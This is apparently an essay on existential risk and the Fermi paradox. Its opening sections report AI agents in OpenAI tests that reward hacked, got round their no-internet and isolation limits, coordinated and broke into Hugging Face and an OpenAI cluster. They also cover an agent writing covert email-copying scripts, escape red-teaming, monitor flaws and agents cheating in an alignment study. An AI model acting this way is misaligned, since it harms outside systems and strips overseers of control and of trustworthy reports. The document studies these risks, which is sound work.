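The first three steps happened at OpenAI in July 2026, while it was testing how well several models could break into software. In each task, the agent had to obtain a hidden code by exploiting one specified weakness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Many of those were probably impossible, but the agents rarely gave up.

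OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Most already had the hidden code but expected OpenAI's scorer to check how they had obtained it. It did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

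The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security team received its first alert about this activity on 19 July. Another team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much that sighting mattered.

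More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack soon joined in, although they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details, and the three investigators spent only six days at the company. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

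Reward hacking is the best-supported step in this chain, because OpenAI watched it increase during training. The last step is the most doubtful, because the agents kept their access only for days, and where they tried to hide their actions, they were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he estimated the damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a disaster, but it is less than 1% of the world's annual output. To cause a collapse, the swarm would have to cut off power, food or water for a long time while people tried to remove it.

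On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* adds that OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. After investigating security incidents with its own models, Anthropic reported that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

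### Two pauses in training

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July attack and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune (2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had also just disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. In one case, the agents had found developer keys to government data, though they collected only public information.

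OpenAI used its second pause in training, which lasted 11 days, to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's account of how the agents got out of their test areas, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

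Three weeks later, METR and Redwood reported several more flaws, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the repairs (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

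The September pause gave OpenAI time to find weaknesses. But both pauses began only after something had gone wrong, and a pause at one company does nothing about similar models elsewhere.

### Deliberate misuse

In the second route, someone obtains a capable model, gets past its safeguards and uses it in an attack. The damage then spreads until society cannot recover.

Getting past the safeguards is the step with the most evidence behind it. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes how a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an openly available language model, for a few hundred dollars, to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Nielsen argues that the problem goes deeper than poor engineering, because the same understanding can serve good and bad purposes. Designers of gene therapies, for example, need viruses that can avoid the immune system.

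The FBI warned on 13 November that hackers were using an openly available AI tool to automate intrusions, from the first search for targets to the theft of data, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, which cites USA Today. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of its July agents.

It is much more doubtful that such an attack would cause a permanent collapse. AI gave beginners little measurable help in the biology laboratory trial described earlier, and even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors able to rebuild. A cyberattack leaves people and most equipment unharmed, so operators can disconnect machines and restore them from backups. Most attackers also want money or political power, which a worldwide collapse would make useless.

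### Wars that leave less time to think

The third route resembles the first step of Garrett's argument. Rival armed forces rely on AI because being slower than the other side is too dangerous, and a false alarm escalates to nuclear war before leaders have time to question it.

Having less time to make decisions would be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the Cuban Missile Crisis at ten times its real speed. The crisis lasts 31 hours, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to dissuade his captain from firing the torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course.

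The July attack suggests another way a war could start by mistake. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had broken into a military network during a crisis, the victim might have spent four days blaming an enemy government. People also guess badly when systems fail. After outages at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and several other organisations in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence was to blame. IBTimes UK reports that investigations have pointed to ordinary faults, including a router installation and a software bug.

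The most doubtful step is the one from a mistaken alarm to a nuclear launch. Leaders have strong reasons to wait, and in 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement offers less protection if a leader has ten minutes to decide and no way to check an AI system's recommendation.

### Losing influence gradually

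The fourth route, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, needs no accident, attack or war. Organisations give work to AI because it is cheaper or faster, and those that refuse fall behind. Governments and companies then need fewer people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so they have less reason to do what people want. Eventually nobody can run essential services without AI, and people can't regain their influence even if they can still vote.

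There is plenty of evidence for the first step. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of their investigation to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the team could properly check. They thought the job would have been impossible in the time available without the agents. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Because each of these decisions is reasonable, the process could continue for a long time without anyone choosing the result.

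Oil states are a partial precedent for the middle of the chain. A government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers, and many such governments are undemocratic, though Norway's is not. The weakest step is the claim that the loss would be permanent. People would still write the laws and own the companies for much of the process, and could require institutions to keep humans in important positions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns of human takeover, in which whoever controls superintelligence seizes power. A few people would keep their influence while everyone else lost theirs, possibly too quickly for laws to prevent it.

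### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) looked for ways in which AI could cause human extinction. They considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate alteration of the climate. They couldn't rule extinction out, but found that it would be extremely difficult to bring about, because people are numerous, adaptable and widely spread. An AI would need four things:

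- the aim of causing extinction
- control over important physical systems
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection

This is more reassuring if those requirements are independent. Suppose each has a one-in-five chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. But a single advance in AI might meet the last three together, which would raise the chance to 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 25. People who expect superintelligence tend to think the abilities will arrive together, while sceptics expect each to present its own obstacles.

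The July agents avoided detection for days, which is some evidence that AI can meet part of the fourth requirement. They showed no aim of causing extinction and couldn't have survived without people to run the computers. The RAND study is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which AI kills everyone soon. It is less relevant to permanent loss of control, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody lived.

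### Will progress continue?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in early 2025 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and that better methods were cutting the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these gains made training about 13 times as effective each year. The number of AI systems of a given ability that companies could run was also growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grew by less than 5%. If AI came to match human researchers while those trends continued, a century of technological progress might fit into a decade.

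Power, chips and training data could all run short before then. The same paper estimates that training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before they reach power and other limits. At 4.5-fold growth a year, they would reach those limits in about six years (ln(10,000)/ln(4.5)), around 2031. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models won't reach human-level intelligence however large they become. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable systems will change society slowly, because organisations take decades to reorganise around a new technology.

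These are serious objections to forecasts of superintelligence within a few years. They are less reassuring about misuse and accidents, because existing models carried out the July attack. Even if progress stopped tomorrow, other developers could catch up with those models and criminals could learn to use them, though defenders would at least know which capabilities to prepare for.

### Protections against more than one danger

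Nielsen compares the dangers of AI to fire. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including alarms, inspections and fire-resistant materials, rather than relying on making matches safe. AI could provide similarly general protection, which would help whether the danger came from a rogue system, a criminal or a hostile state.

**Repairing software** is the most advanced of these protections. AND Magazine, citing CBS News, reports that AI recently helped people find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Once everyone has installed a repair, the flaw is gone for good, so over time this work should favour defenders. Until then, attackers can study the announcement and look for anyone who hasn't installed the repair. If the owners of ten million websites repair 99% of them in a week, 100,000 remain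 vulnerable.

A software fix can take a long time to be released even when it is easy to make. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's programmers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the danger.

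**Forecasting** by AI could give governments earlier warning of threats. An AI system can update thousands of predictions every day, and people can score them once the outcomes are known. The weather model GraphCast earned trust this way, because its forecasts can be compared with the actual weather daily. We can't check a forecast of the first AI takeover against previous takeovers, so a system's good record on elections or prices would be only indirect evidence that we should believe the forecast.

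Negotiation could help with dangers that no country can address alone. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a system that drafts statements meant to win wide agreement within a group. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But the participants were members of the British public, who had much less reason to mislead each other than governments negotiating over weapons.

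AI might also help verify agreements. An AI inspector could read a rival's secret records, report only whether they show a violation, and then be deleted. Each side could prove its compliance without revealing its secrets. But both would have to trust the inspector, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them in some of its analysis. Governments that distrust each other can't use a model to settle a dispute until they can establish that it is honest.

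### AI that works on alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If AI could do alignment research, protection against its dangers might improve as it became more capable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study done in August 2026 through an Anthropic fellowship programme. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery and reward hacking.

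For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. Once an automated monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues held back one further test for each kind.

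The score on each test is the share of the remaining gap that a method closes:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined results from several tests with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that does well on some and badly on others. If a method closes 81% of the gap on two tests and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 54%, but the geometric mean is 19%.

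The best-scoring methods beat the untrained model on the held-back test for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the methods with ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the ten kinds, and the best AI method beat the researchers' ideas on all seven. Anthropic highlights the result for deception, shown in the last row of this table.

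| | AI researchers | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | about $4 per agent | $150 |
| Time available | up to 48 hours | up to 8 hours |
| Number of attempts | about 150 for each problem | 30 ideas in all |
| Could improve a method after seeing its score | yes | no |
| Share of the deception gap closed | 85% | 20% |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, and the rows above the last one show why. The best of 150 attempts also looks better than it is, because some of its lead comes from luck. Still, the agents produced useful methods quickly and cheaply, and starting them from a human idea didn't improve their results.

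In another experiment, closer to how companies might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by rerunning the same method and hoping for a better score by chance. None of the winning methods came from cheating. The check for whether training had damaged other abilities could miss a drop of around ten percentage points. The winning methods made models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, although no single drop was large enough to fail the check.

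The study's most important limit is that it needed a test for each problem, so the agents could not measure progress against forms of misbehaviour that nobody had yet discovered. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only after days of work, which makes experiments slow, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability. The July attack, for example, developed over several days among agents that influenced one another, and would have been hard to find in half-hour experiments on one small model.

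### Which arrives first?

Nielsen points out that AI may speed up the discovery of threats without equally speeding up protection, because society often responds at the pace of its institutions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous technology is ten years away, and a defence takes eight years to invent and one to put in place. The defence would be ready a year before the danger. If AI made all research ten times faster but didn't change how long people take to adopt the result, the danger would arrive in one year and the defence would be ready about ten months later.

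| | Research at the old speed | Research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the danger | 10 years | 1 year |
| Time to invent the defence | 8 years | 0.8 years |
| Time to put it in place | 1 year | 1 year |
| When the defence is ready | 1 year before the danger | nearly 10 months after it |

The defence is late even though AI helped both sides equally. If research on the defence sped up only fivefold, as might happen with slow alignment experiments, the defence would be about 19 months late.

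The July attack fits this pattern. OpenAI already used monitors that read models' written reasoning on many training runs, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is generous because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the attack. OpenAI also found that the safeguards in its public products could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such tests.

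OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Governments and software suppliers could likewise decide in advance who can order a shutdown and how quickly users must install urgent repairs. In the example, putting the defence in place in two months instead of a year would make it ready about two weeks before the danger.

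## World government and population decline as quiet ends to expansion

A civilisation could avoid war, plague and hostile machines and still never reach another star. Its government might forbid anyone to leave, or its people might have so few children that nobody was left to go. Either could end expansion without destroying anything. A ban on leaving is awkward to guard against because some people recommend a powerful world government as protection from the other dangers.

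### The urn of inventions

Bostrom makes the best-known argument for strong worldwide control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. We haven't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and we can't put a ball back once we've drawn it.

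In his main example, anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In the example, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have to explain the danger to persuade other physicists to keep quiet, which would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would work out why, and it could never confiscate all the glass and batteries. Sooner or later people would start destroying cities for revenge, for ransom or out of curiosity.

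According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means something well short of extinction, such as the death of 15% of the world's population. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

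He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | Imagined case | Why devastation follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear weapons that anyone can make | So many people could cause mass destruction that some of them will |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike with little risk of retaliation | A few powerful states have strong reasons to attack first |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than ours | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing a little damage |
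| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody intends harm, but everyone misjudges the risk |

Bostrom then considers general remedies. He argues that stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, and that changing people's motives would do little about type 1. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take. Suppose the number needed could lie anywhere across three powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That range is a factor of two, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, so the chance is 0.3/3, or 10%. Across six powers of ten, it is 5%.

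That leaves preventive policing and effective global governance. Bostrom imagines a form of preventive policing in which everybody wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors around the clock. He calculates that this would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year. Type 2a requires an authority that can restrain states. Some cases require both remedies, since one country that refused to monitor its citizens could start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom also doubts that we could wait for the danger to appear before acting, because we might have only hours or days of warning.

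In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that he had yet to see any data series in which small groups become able to do more damage over time. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, expects scientists to eventually find "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe. He adds that whether a discovery is ruinous depends partly on which defences exist when it arrives. A germ that devastates one population may barely affect another that is already immune. The absence of the trend Hanson describes is only mildly reassuring, since a single discovery could still increase the damage small groups can do, as the chain reaction might have done. But the urn analogy provides no estimate of how likely a black ball is.

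### Hanson's four endings

In Overcoming Bias' *Our Likely Future Filter*, a post from 2026, Hanson argues that the likeliest future filter is a stable, restrictive world government. Talk, travel and trade have been merging the world's cultures for a long time, while governments have become larger, more centralised and more capable. He expects this to continue, even if our civilisation falls and others replace it, until some government can suppress any dissent that might end it. He sees four possible endings:

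1. **Free expansion:** people settle other stars without much control from Earth, and their cultures diverge and compete.
2. **Catastrophe:** a disaster is so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half a billion years for which Earth can still support advanced life.
3. **Controlled expansion:** expeditions leave, but Earth permanently controls them.
4. **Confinement:** a world government becomes so entrenched that it prevents anyone from ever leaving.

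Hanson counts the last three as the future filter and thinks the fourth contributes most. (Controlled expansion might still be visible from far away, in which case it wouldn't help to explain the empty sky.)

He thinks even a full-scale nuclear war would not bring about the second ending. Human survivors might rebuild, and if every human died, another intelligent species could evolve. In an earlier post, Overcoming Bias' *Two Types of Future Filters*, he argued that a disaster that killed nearly all animals and plants would probably still leave complex cells and sexual reproduction, so evolution wouldn't have to repeat its hardest steps. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly estimates in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation is more than 50%.

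These estimates assume that the evolutionary steps from other mammals to us were fairly easy. If language is one of the great bottlenecks, as Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture, half a billion years might not be enough for another species to evolve it. Human extinction alone would then be enough to cause the second ending.

A world government would have a reason to confine its people, because colonists beyond its control could become strange and powerful, then return to fight over Earth. To prevent this, it would need to watch only one planetary system, where a large starship would be hard to hide. A 10-kilogram probe would be much easier to launch in secret, but it could settle another star only if it carried machines that could build everything else on arrival.

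### How AI could keep a government in power

Hanson's only remark on AI is that the trends seem likely to continue if human-level AI comes to dominate society. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib in 2005 that totalitarian regimes last only if they can manage succession. While they have freer rivals, they must expose future leaders to outside ideas or fall behind. He therefore saw the great dangers as technology that solves the problem of succession and movement towards world government.

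AI could solve it. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how a government with no serious rivals could preserve its aims:

- It trains an AI to understand and enforce its constitution, and gives loyal AI systems control of the police and army.
- It stores copies of the original AI in many places and uses error correction to keep them identical.
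- When a difficult case arises, it starts a fresh copy and asks for a ruling, as if a court could consult the people who wrote the constitution.
- It puts the same question to many copies and takes a majority vote, so that random errors cancel out.

They argue that such an institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. This is a claim about feasibility, and it depends on solving the alignment problem, which nobody has done. MacAskill adds that rulers might live indefinitely as digital minds. They might also design their subjects to approve of them, and would then hardly need surveillance.

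Permanent authoritarian rule would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because people could never correct the regime's mistakes or choose a better future. On Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours' profile for people choosing careers, is more doubtful, because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. Caplan's figure is a guess, but a 5% chance of a disaster this size would be alarming.

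### Half a billion years without a lapse

A world government that lasted only a thousand years would be far too short-lived to act as Hanson's filter. To have an even chance of lasting half a billion years, its chance of losing control each year could be no more than about 1.4 in a billion (ln(2) ÷ 500,000,000). It would also have to deflect or survive about 33 asteroids large enough to disrupt photosynthesis, if one arrives every 15 million years.

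Readers of Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias objected that ancient Egypt lasted only three or four thousand years, less than a hundred-thousandth of the time required. They also noticed a tension with his belief that cultures decay without competitors, since a world government would have none. Hanson replied that a stable government might appear only after civilisation had risen and fallen many times.

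But each new civilisation is another chance to expand beyond the planet. Suppose each has a 1% chance of expanding, a 10% chance of permanent confinement and an 89% chance of a collapse that starts the cycle again. Confinement eventually happens in 10 cases out of 11, and expansion in the other. For only one planet in 100 million to produce an expanding civilisation, confinement would have to be about 100 million times as likely as expansion in each cycle.

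AI makes a permanent government more plausible, but it also makes controlled expansion easier. A government that could keep control of its machines for half a billion years could probably rely on them around another star. Finnveden and colleagues note that a stable institution could escape the Sun's expansion by spreading into space. A government would leave the sky empty only if it were capable of near-perfect control and still refused to send out its own machines, much like the stay-at-home AI that Popov imagined.

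A civilisation might well unite before it spreads, because messages cross a planet in a fraction of a second but take years to travel between stars. However, Hanson's trend comes from one species on one planet, which still has about 200 countries, so it is weak evidence that nearly every civilisation would form a world government. A united civilisation would also have to choose confinement. If one world government in a thousand permitted expansion, 100,000 out of 100 million civilisations would still be free to leave. Hanson's argument is therefore more useful as a warning about our own future than as an explanation of why we see no alien civilisations.

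### When the safeguard is the danger

The world government that Bostrom sees as a safeguard could easily become the filter that Hanson describes. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a dominant institution would need enough surveillance to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or settling space. Bostrom wants to prevent the first of these, but the same cameras and police could prevent all three. Caplan warned in 2008 that people who turn to world government for protection from global catastrophes could help bring about something worse.

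Bostrom acknowledges that the wrong ideology could take over a world government and permanently prevent anyone from trying an alternative. He suggests building a surveillance system in advance but leaving it mostly unused, and admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because anyone who seized control of the system could use it.

The choice depends largely on whether civilisation would recover from the disasters that a world government would prevent. Suppose there is a 20% chance of devastation without one, and one devastation in 20 is permanent. The existential risk is then 1%. A government that prevented all devastation but had a 2% chance of becoming permanently oppressive would double that risk, though it would also prevent a great deal of suffering. If half of all devastations were permanent, the existential risk without a government would be 10%, and having the government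 would be much safer. The evidence on nuclear war and pandemics suggests that civilisation would recover from most such disasters, which favours forms of coordination that people can later undo.

Bostrom suggests starting with limited measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories. He also describes a surveillance system that works only with permission from several independent bodies and releases only the information each decision requires. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people could not leave a bad world government as they can a bad country, and argues that the world's problems don't require world government. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, separate states agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

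Expiry dates would help too. If a treaty lapses every 20 years unless its members renew it, and each renewal has a 95% chance of passing, the treaty has only an 8% chance of surviving a thousand years (0.95⁵⁰). Current proposals to pace AI could include such a clause. But a treaty that can lapse may lapse just when people need it, and decades of voluntary negotiation have not rid the world of nuclear weapons. If a black ball let any individual kill billions, limited measures would probably fail. However, we have much better evidence that governments abuse permanent powers than that such a technology exists.

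### Too few children

A civilisation might also end because its people have too few children, without any tyrant or disaster. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes that falling birth rates are the Great Filter. The world's fertility rate, the average number of children per woman, fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, close to the 2.1 or so a population needs to replace itself. Dougan projects that the rate will level off at about 1.35 in the 2200s.

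At that rate, each generation is 64% (1.35/2.1) as large as the one before, so the population falls to a tenth in about five generations, or 150 years. In Dougan's projection, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to ten million around 2550 and drops below 10,000 soon after 3000. With a fertility rate of 0.6, it would reach 10,000 in 2434.

He expects the same of other intelligent species, for four reasons. They will have few predators, so they will not need many young. Medicine will keep more of their young alive. They will invent contraception. Once they are prosperous, other ways of spending their lives will compete with raising children.

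The near-term part of this argument is reasonable. The UN projects a global fertility rate of 1.8 in 2100, and a study in The Lancet projects 1.66, both below replacement. But Dougan's claim that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling fertility rate is too strong. American fertility fell to little more than two children per woman in the 1930s, then rose above three and a half during the baby boom.

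More seriously, he extends an average over many centuries without considering the people who differ from it. Suppose 1% of the world's eight billion people belong to groups that average three children, and those children stay in the groups and also average three, while everyone else averages 1.35.

| Generations from now | Low-fertility majority | High-fertility groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
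| 0 | 7.92 billion | 0.08 billion | 8.0 billion |
| 6 | 0.56 billion | 0.68 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 13 | 0.03 billion | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion |

The population falls for about six generations and then recovers, because by then nearly everyone descends from the groups that kept having children. This assumes that most of those children stay in their groups. If more than 30% adopted the majority's habits, the groups would shrink too, but those that kept more of their children would then outgrow the others. The Amish of North America, who have large families and whose children mostly stay in the community, have doubled in number roughly every 20 years.

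Natural selection also works against lasting population decline. It favours having fewer young only when that leaves more surviving descendants, so a lack of predators wouldn't lead a species to have too few young to survive. For birth rates to explain why we see no alien civilisations, every group on nearly every planet would have to stay below replacement until it died out. Dougan also suggests that a shrinking, ageing population might lose the people it needs to launch starships. This is more plausible, but if numbers later recovered, the decline would only have delayed expansion.

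### From an empty sky to machine minds

Dougan recognises that machines could replace the missing workers and might then settle the Galaxy. Since we see no machines doing this, he infers that machines will not become conscious. He argues that they will remain tools and stop working once their makers have died out.

The inference holds only if other civilisations have built advanced machines, and none will have if life or intelligence is extremely rare. Dougan would first have to show that many civilisations reached our stage, and his case for depopulation doesn't do that.

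Even if many had, the missing evidence would be of expansion rather than consciousness. A conscious machine might be content to stay at home, while one with no inner life could still follow instructions to mine an asteroid, copy itself and launch the copies, even after its owners had died. Bacteria have spread over almost the whole Earth, presumably without being aware of anything.

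## Dangers that reach across a galaxy, and whether settling space protects

Most of the dangers discussed so far threaten a civilisation while it lives on one planet, so one protection, as Garrett suggests, is to settle others. But a few proposed dangers could reach many star systems at once.

### Gamma-ray bursts

A gamma-ray burst is a brief flash of high-energy radiation from the collapse of a massive star or the merger of two neutron stars. Bursts from collapsing stars last longer and are more dangerous. The energy leaves in narrow jets, so a burst harms only planets in its path.

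The flash from a gamma-ray burst hits only half of a planet, and shallow water stops the gamma rays. The greater danger is ozone loss. Gamma rays split nitrogen molecules in the upper atmosphere, and the freed nitrogen combines with oxygen to form nitric oxide, which destroys ozone. For up to a decade, ultraviolet light from the planet's star then reaches the surface and kills plankton, which much of the food chain depends on. A dose of 100 kilojoules per square metre would remove about 91% of the ozone. Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, estimate a 50% chance that the Earth received at least one such dose in the past 500 million years, and a 90% chance over five billion.

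In *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999), Annis used gamma-ray bursts to answer Fermi's question. Astronomers were seeing about 300 bursts a year from roughly a billion galaxies, or one per galaxy every three million years. Annis assumed that each burst killed most land life throughout its galaxy, and that bursts became rarer as star formation declined, following r(t) = r(0) × e^(−t/τ), where r is the burst rate and τ is 2.5 billion years. Under this formula, the typical interval between bursts was about three million years ten billion years ago and is 220 million years now. He estimated that land animals need around 200 million years to develop intelligence, so until recently the gaps were too short. Civilisations might now be appearing all over the Galaxy at about the same time, before any has had time to cross it.

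This would be good news for us, because the obstacle would mostly be gone. Annis thought a burst was unlikely to kill an advanced civilisation, and *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) suggests that a spacefaring species could make itself immune.

But bursts become rarer too gradually in Annis's model to explain why we see no other civilisations. By his formula, one and a half billion years ago they came about every 120 million years. If they came at random, nearly one gap in five would have lasted at least 200 million years, and we should expect one or two such gaps between two billion and one billion years ago. A civilisation that arose in one of them would have had about a billion years to settle the Galaxy.

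The assumption that each burst affects a whole galaxy also looks wrong. Spinelli, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2020), in *The best place and time to live in the Milky Way*, put the lethal range of a typical burst at about 3,000 light-years, in a galaxy some 100,000 light-years across. They also find that lethal explosions were common across nearly the entire disc until about six billion years ago, after which much of the Galaxy became safer. Long bursts seem to come mainly from stars with few heavy elements, and each generation of stars adds heavy elements to the gas that forms the next. Bursts therefore became rarer between 6,500 and 26,000 light-years from the centre, and we live near the outer edge of that region.

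The outskirts became more dangerous, with two to five lethal bursts in the past 500 million years. Piran and Jimenez had found the outskirts safest, but they assumed the Galaxy had the same chemical composition everywhere.

Estimates of the present danger from gamma-ray bursts vary widely. *Astrobiological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts in the Milky Way Galaxy* (2016) finds no significant threat if bursts come only from stars poor in heavy elements. *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* (2024) considers a model in which an exceptionally bright burst came from an unusually narrow jet. If that model is right, every part of the Galaxy suffers a mass extinction about once every 500 million years.

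Even frequent gamma-ray bursts might not prevent intelligence from evolving. Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy*, worked out when a burst could have wiped out our own ancestors. Before about 540 million years ago, life didn't depend on an ozone layer. Our ancestors lived under water until roughly 375 million years ago, and later spent most of the age of the dinosaurs in burrows or active only at night. That leaves at most 200 million years of exposure, during which the expected number of lethal bursts was about 0.35. On this estimate, the high-risk zone extends only 4,000 light-years from the galactic centre.

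Our ancestors are a biased sample, because we could only have descended from survivors. Sade and colleagues answer that if a burst had ended our line, another would probably have taken its place, delayed by at most about 100 million years. That is speculative, but Earth's recovery from other mass extinctions supports it.

Bursts are far too rare to be a future filter. Sade and colleagues use a rate of about one lethal burst every 570 million years for our part of the Galaxy. At that rate, a civilisation that needs 10,000 years to reach the stars would have a 1 in 57,000 chance of being hit by one first, and even then it could shelter people and some crops until the ozone recovered.

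### Vacuum decay

The vacuum, the state of space when it contains no particles, may not have the lowest possible energy. The fields that fill space may be metastable, like a ball that stays in a hollow on a hillside even though the valley floor is lower. Quantum mechanics would then allow a tiny region to jump to the lower-energy state. If that region were large enough to keep growing, it would become a bubble that expands at almost the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. We would have no warning, because the first light from the bubble would reach us at almost the same time as the bubble.

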